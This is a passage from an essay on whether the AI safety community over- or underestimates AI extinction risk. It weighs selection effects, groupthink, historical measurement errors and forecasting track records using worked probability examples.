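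Earlier errors had gone the other way. All but two of Michelson's 100 results from 1879 were above today's value, according to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*. *Comparing the data of Michelson and Newcomb* reports that his 1924 estimate was only about 4 km/s too high. The 1879 results are weaker evidence than the later cluster, because they come from one experimenter and Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements were closer to the truth. Still, the published values changed enough over the years that one physicist proposed that light was slowing down, and another proposed that its speed rose and fell in a regular cycle.

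In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of the speed of light and other physical constants with later values. They found that physicists had regularly understated their uncertainty. Such overconfidence can accompany a measurement that is too high or one that is too low.

Engineers exposed the error in the accepted value for the speed of light. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British radar system for guiding bombers, found that the official value gave distances that were consistently off. Carl Aslakson, working on an American system, found the same problem when he compared radar distances with ground surveys. After checking his equipment for faults, he calculated the speed of light from the known distances. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently reached almost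 the same figure.

A survey published soon afterwards averaged the old and new results, which brought its recommended value closer to the truth but left it too low. By 1953 physicists compiling the constants had dropped every measurement made before Aslakson's. Once they had good evidence of the direction of the error, averaging the old results with the new ones gave a less accurate value than using the new ones alone.

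Physicists can also guard against this kind of error without knowing its direction. In a recent experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, an outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six groups analysed the results with further hidden changes. They removed these only after finishing their analyses, so nobody could stop looking for mistakes because the result looked familiar. A rough equivalent for AI risk would be for people to write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, though those who had read the same books would still share any errors they took from them.

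### Experts who erred towards calm

In the best-known work on like-minded groups, members underestimated danger, though a critic might suspect that such people tend to frighten one another when they discuss it. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in the 1970s with studies of American policy failures, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The first symptom on his list was an "illusion of invulnerability", which made members too optimistic and too willing to take risks.

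In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous cites Janis on Pearl Harbor and adds the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission. NASA had officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If that had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. A single disaster can therefore be strong evidence against a very low estimate.

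These cases show that a like-minded group can badly underestimate a danger, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because Janis set out to explain fiascos and needless precautions rarely cause them. His groups were also judging plans they wanted to succeed, whereas members of the AI safety community are mostly judging the danger from other people's projects. Some members do work for AI developers, though, and may have similar reasons for optimism.

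Climate science is a closer comparison, because its experts were estimating a danger to the world. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists lean towards less alarming predictions. They cited studies in which some important effects of global warming had turned out larger than the leading international assessments projected. They also examined predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They thought this tendency arose because scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for mild ones.

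This is better evidence than Janis's about the direction of a group's error, since it compares some projections with later observations. But Brysse and colleagues chose the cases they examined, and they acknowledged that scientists had overpredicted some effects, though less often. Their explanation also depends on a professional culture that rewards restraint, so it would apply to AI risk only to the extent that the AI safety community has a similar culture.

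### What feedback changes

The even balance of errors in the older polling data owes something to the fact that pollsters learn from their mistakes. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues say they would have been surprised to find a lasting lean, because pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct one. Suppose a group has a steady bias and removes a fraction *k* of it each time it learns the right answer:

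next bias = (1 − *k*) × last bias

If *k* is 0.5, a bias of 4 points shrinks to 2 after one election, 1 after two and 0.5 after three. If *k* is 1.5, the group overcorrects and a bias of +4 becomes −2, which is roughly what some people think happened to the polls in 2026. If *k* is 0, the bias stays at 4. Real polling is messier because each election brings new sources of error, but the formula shows why a group that gets regular feedback is unlikely to keep a large bias for long.

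The AI safety community gets almost no feedback on its estimate of extinction risk (*k* is close to 0). Humanity's survival would barely help distinguish a 10% estimate from a 1% one, and nobody could learn from extinction. Members can get feedback on related questions, such as how fast AI improves, but this helps only to the extent that errors on those questions resemble errors about extinction. That resemblance can't be assumed, since forecasters have erred in opposite directions on AI and on green technology.

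The AI safety community is therefore more like the physicists between 1935 and the radar measurements than like the pollsters. Those physicists kept producing results by several methods, but their error stayed in the same direction because nothing outside their own work corrected it. If the AI safety community began with a bias, it too could keep that bias for decades. The polls' balanced record does not show that such a bias would be equally likely to be upward or downward, because an uncorrected group keeps whatever lean its founders, recruitment and incentives gave it.

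## The case that the community overestimates the risk

Critics can reply that members of the AI safety community resemble one another because of who chooses to join. People join because they already think AI is dangerous, and those who find the case weak do something else. This selection also raises the members' average estimate of the risk.

This is the right kind of argument because the direction of the error comes from whatever made the members alike. In the earlier formula, it is a claim about the bias *b*, since alarmed people would be more eager to join any version of the community. AI Impacts has made a similar argument about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: the people who expect it soonest may be the most likely to work on it.

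### How fair-minded people can form a worried group

Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, and everyone who hears the case for danger estimates the risk. Their errors follow the same bell curve as in the earlier example, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The most worried 10% then join the community.

Joining takes an estimate of about 16% or more. The members' average error is the height of the bell curve at that cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share of people beyond it (0.1):

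members' average log-odds = −2.94 + 0.1755/0.1 = −1.19

This corresponds to a risk of 23%. The nine tenths who stay out average −3.14, or about 4%. Nobody in this example has reasoned badly or copied anyone else, and the errors still cancel out across all the hearers.

The members also end up with similar estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Nine out of ten put the risk between 16% and 35%. Even the least worried member is more worried than 90% of the people who heard the same case.

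Some people in or near the real community put the risk at 5% or 10%, so worry can't be the only thing that decides who joins. People also join because a friend did, because they enjoy philosophy or because someone offers them a job. If *r* is the correlation between people's estimates and their inclination to join, the members' average error is *r* times what it would be if only worry mattered.

| Share of hearers who join | Members' average, only worry matters | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
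|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 22% | 9% |

Far fewer than a tenth of the people who hear about AI risk end up working on it, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. If one in a thousand joins the community and the correlation is 0.5, members' estimates average 22%, close to the median of 25% at the 2026 summit. Selection for alarm could therefore produce an estimate about as high as the community's even if the evidence supported only 5%.

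But the 5% was an assumption. If the evidence had supported 22%, the same people could have joined with the same estimates and been right, while the average person who heard the case for danger would have greatly underestimated the risk. If the evidence had supported 40%, the community's estimate would have been too low, even though more alarmed people were more likely to join. So critics also need to show that people who hear the case judge the risk about right on average, before deciding whether to join.

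### People choose what they overrate

Economists have studied the same effect in people choosing what to do. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered people who try to pick the action most likely to succeed. Each person overrates some actions and underrates others, and is more likely to pick an overrated one because the error makes it look better. Their errors can average zero across all the actions but above zero across the ones they choose.

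The same reasoning applies to choosing a problem to work on. Suppose someone compares ten threats to humanity, each with a real probability of 5%, and makes independent errors of the same size as before. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 in log-odds, so the threat that looks worst will typically look about 20% likely. Someone who then works on that threat will meet colleagues who made a similar error about it. For the same reason, we should expect specialists in pandemics or nuclear war to overestimate the risks they study.

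The people in Van den Steen's model don't lower their estimates to correct for this, because they start from different background beliefs and each trusts their own. When they find that others rate an action less highly, they conclude that the others started from mistaken beliefs. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, had already found that this mechanism leads people to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, which makes it harder for them to learn.

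Applied to AI, though, the theorem also implies an effect in the opposite direction. It concerns how likely one's own actions are to succeed, and people who work on AI safety usually hope to reduce the danger. Someone certain that humanity is doomed has as little reason to join them as someone certain that it is safe. Those who do join will tend to overrate both the danger and how much their work can reduce it.

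Suppose AI risk would be 20% without safety work, and the work removes a quarter of that, leaving 15%. A member who thinks the initial risk is 30% and the work removes half will also estimate the final risk at 15%. The two errors cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. The error about the initial risk is probably larger, since people's estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. Still, selection for alarm may distort a member's estimate of the initial risk more than their estimate of the final risk.

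### Dropping out one argument at a time

The economist Philip Trammell described a filter that operates during the debate itself. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces his account on LessWrong and adds some thoughts about AI.

In Trammell's model, people hear a first argument for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money. How convincing the argument seems to them depends on its real strength plus a random error. People who don't find it convincing enough say why and leave. The rest hear a second argument, and so on.

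Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of ten arguments, each argument convinces 80% of the people who hear it, and only those who are convinced go on to the next. 200 people drop out at the first argument, 160 at the second and 128 at the third. Only 107 people, or 11%, accept all ten.

To those 107 people, the case looks very secure. Of the 134 people who heard the tenth argument, 80% believe the claim, so believers can truthfully say that most people who have studied the matter in depth agree with them. Individual objections also look weak. A sceptic who left at the fourth argument disagrees with 410 of the 512 people who heard it, and about four in five of the people who heard the argument that any other sceptic rejected found it convincing. Yet if all 1,000 people had heard all ten arguments, about 107 would still have accepted the whole case.

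Small errors also add up. If the random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the people who accept an argument overrate it by about 0.35 on average. Those who accept all ten arguments overrate the case by about 3.5 in total.

Believers would have much the same experience if they were right. Suppose the arguments were better and each convinced 90% of the people who heard it. Nine in ten people who considered an objection would then reject it, up from eight in ten, and believers would struggle to notice the difference. But the share of people who start on the case and end up accepting all of it would rise from 11% to 35%. An outsider can therefore learn more by finding out what everyone who heard the case concluded than by asking only those who stayed.

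The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, pointed out that a bad early argument can protect later ones from criticism. Some email fraudsters tell stories so implausible that only the most trusting people reply, so they don't have to deal with doubters. Similarly, if a movement's opening claims strike most people as absurd, its later claims may face little criticism because the likely critics have already left.

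The model is simpler than real debates, but Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong member, thought its conclusion would still hold if people heard the arguments in any order and left when they lost patience with the whole subject. Raemon, also a member, was less impressed. Raemon had hesitated to accept the case for danger, worried that clever arguments might make a false claim convincing, but came to accept it over about four years. Reading critics, including Robin Hanson, helped persuade Raemon because they seemed not to understand or address the main points.

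Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but thought the filter was so strong that arguments alone could provide only limited evidence. In Trammell's model, criticism will be bad whether or not the claim is true, because people who leave early never study the later arguments and so answer them poorly.

### An unequal search for arguments

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in an essay why very high risk estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time arguing that AI was dangerous, and that he knew of no community that had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

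He quoted a fellow forecaster who compared the worried researchers to Christian apologists, people who defend Christianity by argument. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of apologetics, so even a fair-minded apologist may come to feel that the common objections all have good answers and that the critics don't know them. The forecaster thought Marxists and libertarians probably felt the same way about their own views.

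The forecaster also described the kinds of people who leave the debate about AI, such as a neuroscientist who thinks much larger neural networks will never have the relevant abilities, an engineer who finds progress slow, or a policy specialist who expects things to turn out safe by default. They would probably lose the argument if pressed for reasons on the spot. Their case might be much stronger if they had to spend years on it, but people who think the danger is one in a million rarely spend years writing about it. Even the researchers the community regards as its sceptics, such as Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, thought AI was a very big deal.

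Sempere added that newcomers tend to have their own reasons for rejecting the case, so an advocate can win each argument separately without ever facing all the objections together. Judging the case properly would mean collecting the evidence on both sides and weighing it as a whole.

The forecaster who drew the comparison with apologists admitted that the same filter operates on new scientific theories that most people reject, and that it "doesn't track whether or not they are ultimately vindicated". Defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up large collections of answers to creationists. A lopsided supply of arguments is a reason to put less trust in one's sense of winning, but it doesn't show that the side with more arguments is wrong.

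Sempere also suspected that social pressure raised estimates. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often became more worried about AI, and he thought local leaders treated high estimates as a mark of rationality. He argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

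Some of this came from Sempere's involvement with a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) used to organise. He quoted a CFAR co-founder who had since left and who alleged that a partly hidden aim of its early workshops was to frighten participants about AI and perhaps recruit them. Sempere said that his experience might not generalise, and that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and tried to improve.

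This is more direct evidence of an upward push than the shortage of counter-arguments, since it describes people trying to raise others' estimates. But it comes from a few witnesses with strong feelings about a few organisations, and it doesn't show how far the estimates moved. After allowing for these worries, Sempere still put the chance of doom at about 10%, much lower than the estimates he was criticising but well above the superforecasters' median.

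### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied at length in the comments. He accepted that selection effects exist but thought they mattered much less than Sempere believed.

He argued that we would also expect to see many arguments for a view if it were right, because people accept arguments they find correct and pass them on. Counting the arguments on each side therefore doesn't show that they were selected for something other than truth. Showing that requires knowing something about the people making the arguments or the process that produced them. He also thought that effective altruists and rationalists were more inclined than Christian apologists to look for flaws in their own reasoning.

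Sempere remarked that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to say that Bensinger was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to worry less about AI. Another commenter thought one such post counted for little compared with everything Bensinger's institute had written about the danger. Bensinger objected that critics were setting a trap: if advocates gave mostly arguments for danger, critics would suspect them of hiding the arguments against it, and if they gave equal numbers on both sides, critics would doubt that they thought the risk was high.

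Sempere replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding arguments. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God's existence without any conspiracy, and the same problem can arise in an honest community. Bensinger's list is good evidence that he is honest, but Sempere's argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

Bensinger's best reply was that the search for arguments has diminishing returns. After decades of debate, he argued, few important arguments remain for either side to find, so it matters less if one side searches ten times as hard. Suppose each unit of effort uncovers half of a side's remaining arguments. If the sceptics have put in one unit and the worried researchers ten, the sceptics have found 50% of their arguments and the researchers 99.9% of theirs. If they have put in five and fifty units instead, the sceptics have found 97%, and someone who reads both sides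 will miss very little.

The strength of this reply depends on how much serious work the sceptics have done. Bensinger himself said people may have put more total effort into arguments against the danger, but that this effort was shallower, the kind of thinking that goes into winning a casual conversation or writing a newspaper column. If so, the sceptics may be nearer one unit than five. Some of the search also has to begin again when the technology changes. Sempere thought many of the early arguments had assumed a kind of AI quite unlike today's systems, and he wasn't sure which of them still applied. Bensinger thought modern methods increase the danger because they give engineers little understanding of how a system reasons.

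Bensinger said that the social pressure towards calm in the wider culture is stronger than the pressure towards alarm in the Bay Area. He had heard conflicting accounts of CFAR, but the two workshops he had attended seemed honest to him. He also pointed out that his institute's founders had originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and changed their minds after examining their assumption that it would go well. So alarm can't have drawn the founders to the subject, though it may well have drawn the people who joined later.

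### What the argument needs

Selection for alarm gives a reason to think the community overestimates the risk, but three things have to be true before critics can read the size of the exaggeration from the gap between the community and everyone else:

1. The people who joined were more worried because of errors, and not because they had better evidence.
2. Members have not already lowered their estimates to allow for selection.
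3. The people whose estimates critics use for comparison have not selected themselves for calm.

In the example at the start of this section, every difference between people's estimates was an error. If instead half of the gap in log-odds between the members' 23% and the general average of 5% came from good evidence that most people had missed, the right answer would be about 11%. The community's estimate would still be too high, but the average hearer's would be too low by the same distance in log-odds.

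One of Sempere's fellow forecasters suggested checking whether better-informed people tend to take one side. That test is sensible for many disputes, but Trammell's filter can bias it, because people who find the early arguments convincing are the ones who stay long enough to become well informed. A better test would pay people who had shown no interest in AI risk to study the whole case and the best objections to it.

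Members probably differ a great deal in whether they allow for selection. In a comment on Sempere's essay, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, found the arguments of the most worried experts fairly persuasive but had lowered their own estimate to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. They called this deferring "at a discount". Another commenter suspected that people often say 5% when they mean that they can't rule something out, and asked why the figure wasn't one in a thousand.

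If members have already made the correction, outsiders who make it again will go too far. In the original example, a full correction takes the members from 23% to 5%. An outsider who didn't know this and applied the same correction again would arrive at 0.9%. Worried people who expect others to discount their estimates may also be tempted to exaggerate, so that others end up with the estimate they want. The staff member raised this possibility, though someone who replied had seen no sign of it.

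Many people probably also correct too little for selection. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel 2018) models investors who judge a new project by the returns on earlier ones that made a similar impression. They see results only for projects that somebody chose to carry out, so they become too optimistic and invest too much. A newcomer who judges the case for AI risk by asking people who work on it makes the same mistake, because they don't hear from the people who looked into it and left.

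More study may not correct an overestimate of the risk. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, found that people rely too much on information they think is more precise than it is. This makes them too sure of their conclusions, and their overconfidence tends to grow as they gather more data. Someone who joined the community because they overrated abstract arguments about AI would give too much weight to further abstract arguments. The same would be true of a sceptic who overrated the lessons of earlier technologies.

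The choice of comparison group can also make a large difference. In the table below, the evidence always supports 5% and the community always averages 23%.

| Group used for comparison | Its average estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone who did not join | 4% |
| The more worried half of all hearers | 10% |
| The less worried half | 2% |
| The least worried tenth | 0.9% |

In log-odds, the community and the least worried tenth are equally far from the right answer. A critic who compared the two groups would find a gap of more than twenty to one and might wrongly attribute all of it to the community's alarm.

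Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of extinction forecasts, think that AI researchers and forecasters, the groups usually compared with the AI safety community, also lean towards alarm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who believe this can reasonably fear it. They suspect that worry about extinction also draws people into forecasting, a field that overlaps with effective altruism. They say that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. If they are right about researchers and forecasters, the evidence may support an even lower estimate than those groups give.

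They also argue that the scoring of forecasts encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an unlimited penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. This overstates the effect. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their average probability, so one who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should report 2.55%. That is closer to 5% than to 0.1% in log-odds, but the score has not caused any exaggeration, because 2.55% is the probability this forecaster believes.

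Their argument about selection is stronger, but it may not hold for every group. Some people who believe AI will change the world choose to build it because they expect the change to be good, while people who expect a disaster might refuse to work on it. It is also unclear how selection affected the superforecasters. Few of those in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was well under 1%. Critics who measure the community's estimates against that median have to explain why superforecasters would judge an unfamiliar danger correctly, just as the community's defenders have to explain why they would underestimate it.

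## The case that the community saw the risk early

Defenders of the AI safety community can accept most of what critics say about its make-up, because we should expect the same make-up if the community is right. The first people to notice a new danger will be few, and they will probably resemble one another, because people with similar training and reading tend to notice the same things. They will also be more worried than everyone else, because they know about the danger.

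The journalist Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says he used to count the community's small size against it. He went to an effective altruism conference in 2015, found that most people there wanted to talk about AI, and wrote a worried article about it. If AI were so important, he thought, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in trying. He trusts the people who expected transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more". He works for one of the field's main funders.

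Noosphere89 quotes an interview that helps explain why so few people might see something early. The speaker says that in mathematics and theoretical physics, the ability to reach a result from little evidence drops steeply below the very best people. Without Einstein, others would eventually have discovered general relativity, but they would have needed more data. The speaker thinks machine learning depends more on experiment and engineering, so the comparison with Einstein is weaker there. Noosphere89 concludes that it is very hard to tell a small group that is right from one that is wrong because of a selection effect.

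### Looking for contrarians who are right

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky suggested a way to find people whose unpopular opinions deserve trust. Some people are drawn to unpopular views in general, so someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Others hold an unpopular view because they looked into it carefully, and they should tend to be right about other things too. Yudkowsky proposed asking ten thousand educated people about a long list of disputed claims, picking out those who correctly answered a few settled questions, and seeing what they believed about the open ones.

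The difficulty is choosing which questions count as settled. Yudkowsky's main examples were atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the claim that beings physically identical to us but without consciousness are impossible. A commenter asked how people who couldn't follow the physics could treat many-worlds as settled when some physicists reject it. Yudkowsky warned that a longer list would be more likely to contain a mistake.

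The method would work especially badly on the AI safety community. Many members learned about both many-worlds and AI risk from Yudkowsky, so their agreement with him about physics is not independent evidence that they are right about AI. When another commenter worried that readers would copy the approved answers, the reply was that nobody would use those questions to poll LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat", and preferred to judge the arguments themselves.

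### Two explanations for the same averages

In the main example of selection for alarm, the evidence supported a risk of 5%, the community's average estimate was 23%, and everyone else's was 4%. Suppose instead that the evidence supports 23%. The tenth of people who have studied the evidence say 23%, and the rest say 4%.

| | Selection for alarm | Selection for early insight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the evidence supports | 5% | 23% |
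| Community's average | 23% | 23% |
| Everyone else's average | 4% | 4% |
| Community's error in log-odds | +1.75 | 0 |
| Everyone else's error in log-odds | −0.20 | −1.95 |

An observer who knows only the averages can't tell which column describes the real world. If the estimates are spread out in the same way within each group, even a list of everyone's answers would not help. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the estimates should still think so afterwards, and should put the risk at 14%, halfway between 5% and 23%. Defenders are right that a small, worried and uniform group may have seen something early, but so far they have no more reason to believe that it did than critics have to believe the opposite.

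Other facts would differ, though:

| What an observer could check | Selection for alarm | Selection for early insight |
|---|---|---|
| What randomly chosen people conclude after studying the whole case | About 5% | About 23% |
| What members thought when they first heard the case | Already worried | Not very worried until they learned more |
| What happens to other people's estimates as the evidence spreads | They stay low | They rise towards 23% |
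| How well members answer related questions | No better than other people | Better |

A study of randomly chosen people could be small. If 20 people made independent errors of the size assumed earlier, their average would typically be within about 0.22 of the right answer in log-odds, far less than the 1.75 between the two explanations. But the organisers would have to choose the reading carefully, because a one-sided reading list would give all 20 people the same error.

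Members' histories are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for years, laughed when he first heard about it at a picnic in 2013. His worry grew slowly, which fits early insight better than the idea that only people who are alarmed from the start join. But it would also have grown slowly if he had been picking up his colleagues' opinions. Matthews's change of mind is ambiguous in the same way, since a growing movement can persuade outsiders whether or not it is right.

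### Worrying before the evidence arrives

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives a reason why people outside the community might be too calm. He noticed that people became much more worried each time a company released a more capable model, even when they had expected the improvement. He argues that if someone can already predict that much better AI will frighten them, they should be more worried now.

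In his main example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person will probably become slightly more worried, but they also have a small chance of becoming much less worried, so the expected change in their estimate is zero. Someone makes a mistake if they put the risk at 10% today because GPT-6 seems remote, then jump to 50% when they encounter it.

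The same reasoning limits the chance anyone should give to a large rise in their own estimate. Suppose someone's estimate is *p*, and they see a chance *q* that it will later be *x* times as large. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, so *q* × *xp* can't be more than *p*, which means *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever saying 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever saying 10%. Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, because that would raise their estimated chance of avoiding doom from 0.01% to 1%.

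A sceptic who is waiting for expert approval should still give the danger some probability now. If they would put it at 1% after seeing a paper about it in a leading journal, and they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, they should already put it at 0.1% or more.

Carlsmith found he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. He realised he would be more frightened than that when he faced such machines, and soon raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

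If many outsiders are making the same mistake, the community may consist largely of people who worried in advance, and others will catch up. But Carlsmith's rule shows only that a person's present estimate conflicts with the one they expect to hold later, and the later one may be wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will be terrified on the plane, but that gives them no reason to think a crash is more likely. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. The rule also gives no reason to change to a sceptic who honestly expects to stay calm as AI improves, because their present and expected future estimates agree.

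Rising worry doesn't always mean that someone's first estimate was too low, either. In an example Carlsmith took from the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see an all-clear sign after one mile. If they pass that point without seeing one, their estimate should rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe can expect to become a little more worried in the same way, but this would not explain a jump to 50%.

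### COVID-19 as a track record

Defenders of the community often point to its record on other dangers. In *The Path to Reason* (2020), Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist blogger, wrote that rationalists "basically got everything about COVID-19 right", months before most officials, journalists and experts. Rationalists had discussed the virus privately in January and published warnings by late February. Falkovich hoped this would make people slightly more willing to listen to the community's next warning.

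In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, Yarrow, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the dates and called the story of LessWrong's early warning a myth. In a poll from 24 to 26 January 2020, 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. On 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that leading experts thought a pandemic likely. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned of severe disruption on 25 February, three days before LessWrong's most prominent post telling people to prepare.

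Yarrow's check covers public posts, so it can't rule out earlier private preparation. Plenty of respected people were also slower to see the risk. KFF Health News reports that Paul Offit, a leading vaccine developer, said on 2 March that he couldn't imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage flu does each year. In *Monastery and Throne*, Falkovich and Speyer quote a tweet by Dominic Cummings, then a powerful adviser to the British prime minister, who credited posts by Falkovich and another blogger, Scott Alexander, with helping Downing Street see that its policy was badly wrong. But as one commenter on Yarrow's post pointed out, this shows only that Cummings read rationalist blogs, not that the bloggers were ahead of people he didn't read.

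Alexander was more modest, giving himself a B-minus in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He said it had been really hard in mid-February to predict the pandemic's scale, and as evidence he pointed out that he hadn't published an official prediction himself.

Gregory Lewis, a biorisk researcher within effective altruism whom Yarrow quotes, gives the most balanced verdict. In April 2020 he said that many effective altruists he knew had recognised the threat before most people, especially non-experts. He also thought that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement's discussions, and that people who knew the subject well tended to think worse of those discussions. Being earlier than the public is some evidence of good judgement, but the community also estimates AI risk to be far higher than many specialists do.

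People who notice a danger early can later overestimate it. *How we failed*, a critique of the community's response to the pandemic, describes members who were slow to resume fairly safe activities, such as meeting outdoors, even after they were fully vaccinated.

### The warnings nobody remembers

People remember small groups whose warnings came true and forget most of the others. Suppose 1,000 small groups raise an unusual alarm and 50 of them are right. Decades later, people remember 40 of the 50 that were right but only 19 of the 950 that were wrong. Someone who looks only at the remembered groups will find that about two thirds of them were right, although only one in twenty of all the groups was.

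The Extropians, an online group of technological optimists in the 1990s, came close to being forgotten in this way. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) searched their archives for *A double feature on the Extropians* and found that they had covered much of today's debate about AI and existential risk by 1996. Prominent members included Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* later brought AI risk to a wide audience. Seven Extropians also made predictions in 1995, and Matthews cites their record as a case of speculation going badly wrong. Anyone who remembers the group only for its early interest in AI will think better of its foresight than someone who reads the whole archive.

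One way round the problem is to let someone else choose which forecasters to examine. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took his from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, though even that list leaves out people who never became well known. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) summarises his verdict on their record as "overall quite bad". Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, had reached a more favourable verdict, and a commenter thought some of the scoring behind it was still too harsh. The scorers had marked the novelist Robert Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years.

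A single group can also forget its own failures. If it makes 20 bold claims, each with a 10% chance of being right, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be right. On average two will be, and its members can honestly cite them. A commenter on Yarrow's post wanted to check the rationalists' other supposed successes, such as cryptocurrency and the rapid progress of large AI models, by asking exactly what they had predicted and whether others had too.

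Some claims of success don't depend on any event. One reader of Falkovich's essay counted AI risk among the things rationalists had got right because celebrities and other mainstream figures now discussed it. Carlsmith, who sympathizes with the worried side, complains about people whose theories make no firm predictions before the catastrophe, except the ones they want credit for "after-the-fact".

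### Foreseeing AI's importance and foreseeing a catastrophe

Matthews credits the people he met in 2015 with a shared willingness to believe that AI might improve quickly and transform society. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be, and still do. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of past technology predictions, suggests that the difference between foreseeing what AI can do and foreseeing its effects matters. Its author has the impression that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what technology would be able to do, but have shown little ability to predict its long-term social consequences.

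Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic saw a 10% chance that AI would transform the world this century, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did, for an overall risk of 0.5%. A worried researcher gave 90% and 25%, for an overall risk of 22.5%. If both now become certain that AI will transform the world, the sceptic's estimate rises to 5% and the researcher's to 25%. The sceptic's 2015 estimate was probably much too low, and the researcher's estimate is now five times the sceptic's, down from 45 times. They still disagree about how likely catastrophe is if AI transforms the world, and the researcher's success in predicting AI's importance doesn't directly settle that.

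Defenders can reply that the community's success in foreseeing AI's importance is still indirect evidence, because people who judged one hard question well may judge the next one well too. The observer described earlier was evenly split between selection for alarm and selection for early insight. If this success is twice as likely under selection for early insight as under selection for alarm, the observer should become 67% confident in early insight and raise their estimate of the risk from 14% to 17%. The factor of two is a guess, and it should be smaller if the community's detailed expectations proved inaccurate.

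The community's early record is mixed in its details. *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) reproduces a post by a writer named Luke, who asked Anthropic's AI, Claude, to assess several of the field's early texts. By Luke's summary, Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what form the technology would take. Luke chose the texts himself and hadn't checked the assessments. Some early arguments also lost support after people challenged them. According to *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a number of people became more sympathetic to the idea that AI would advance gradually after others published the case for it.

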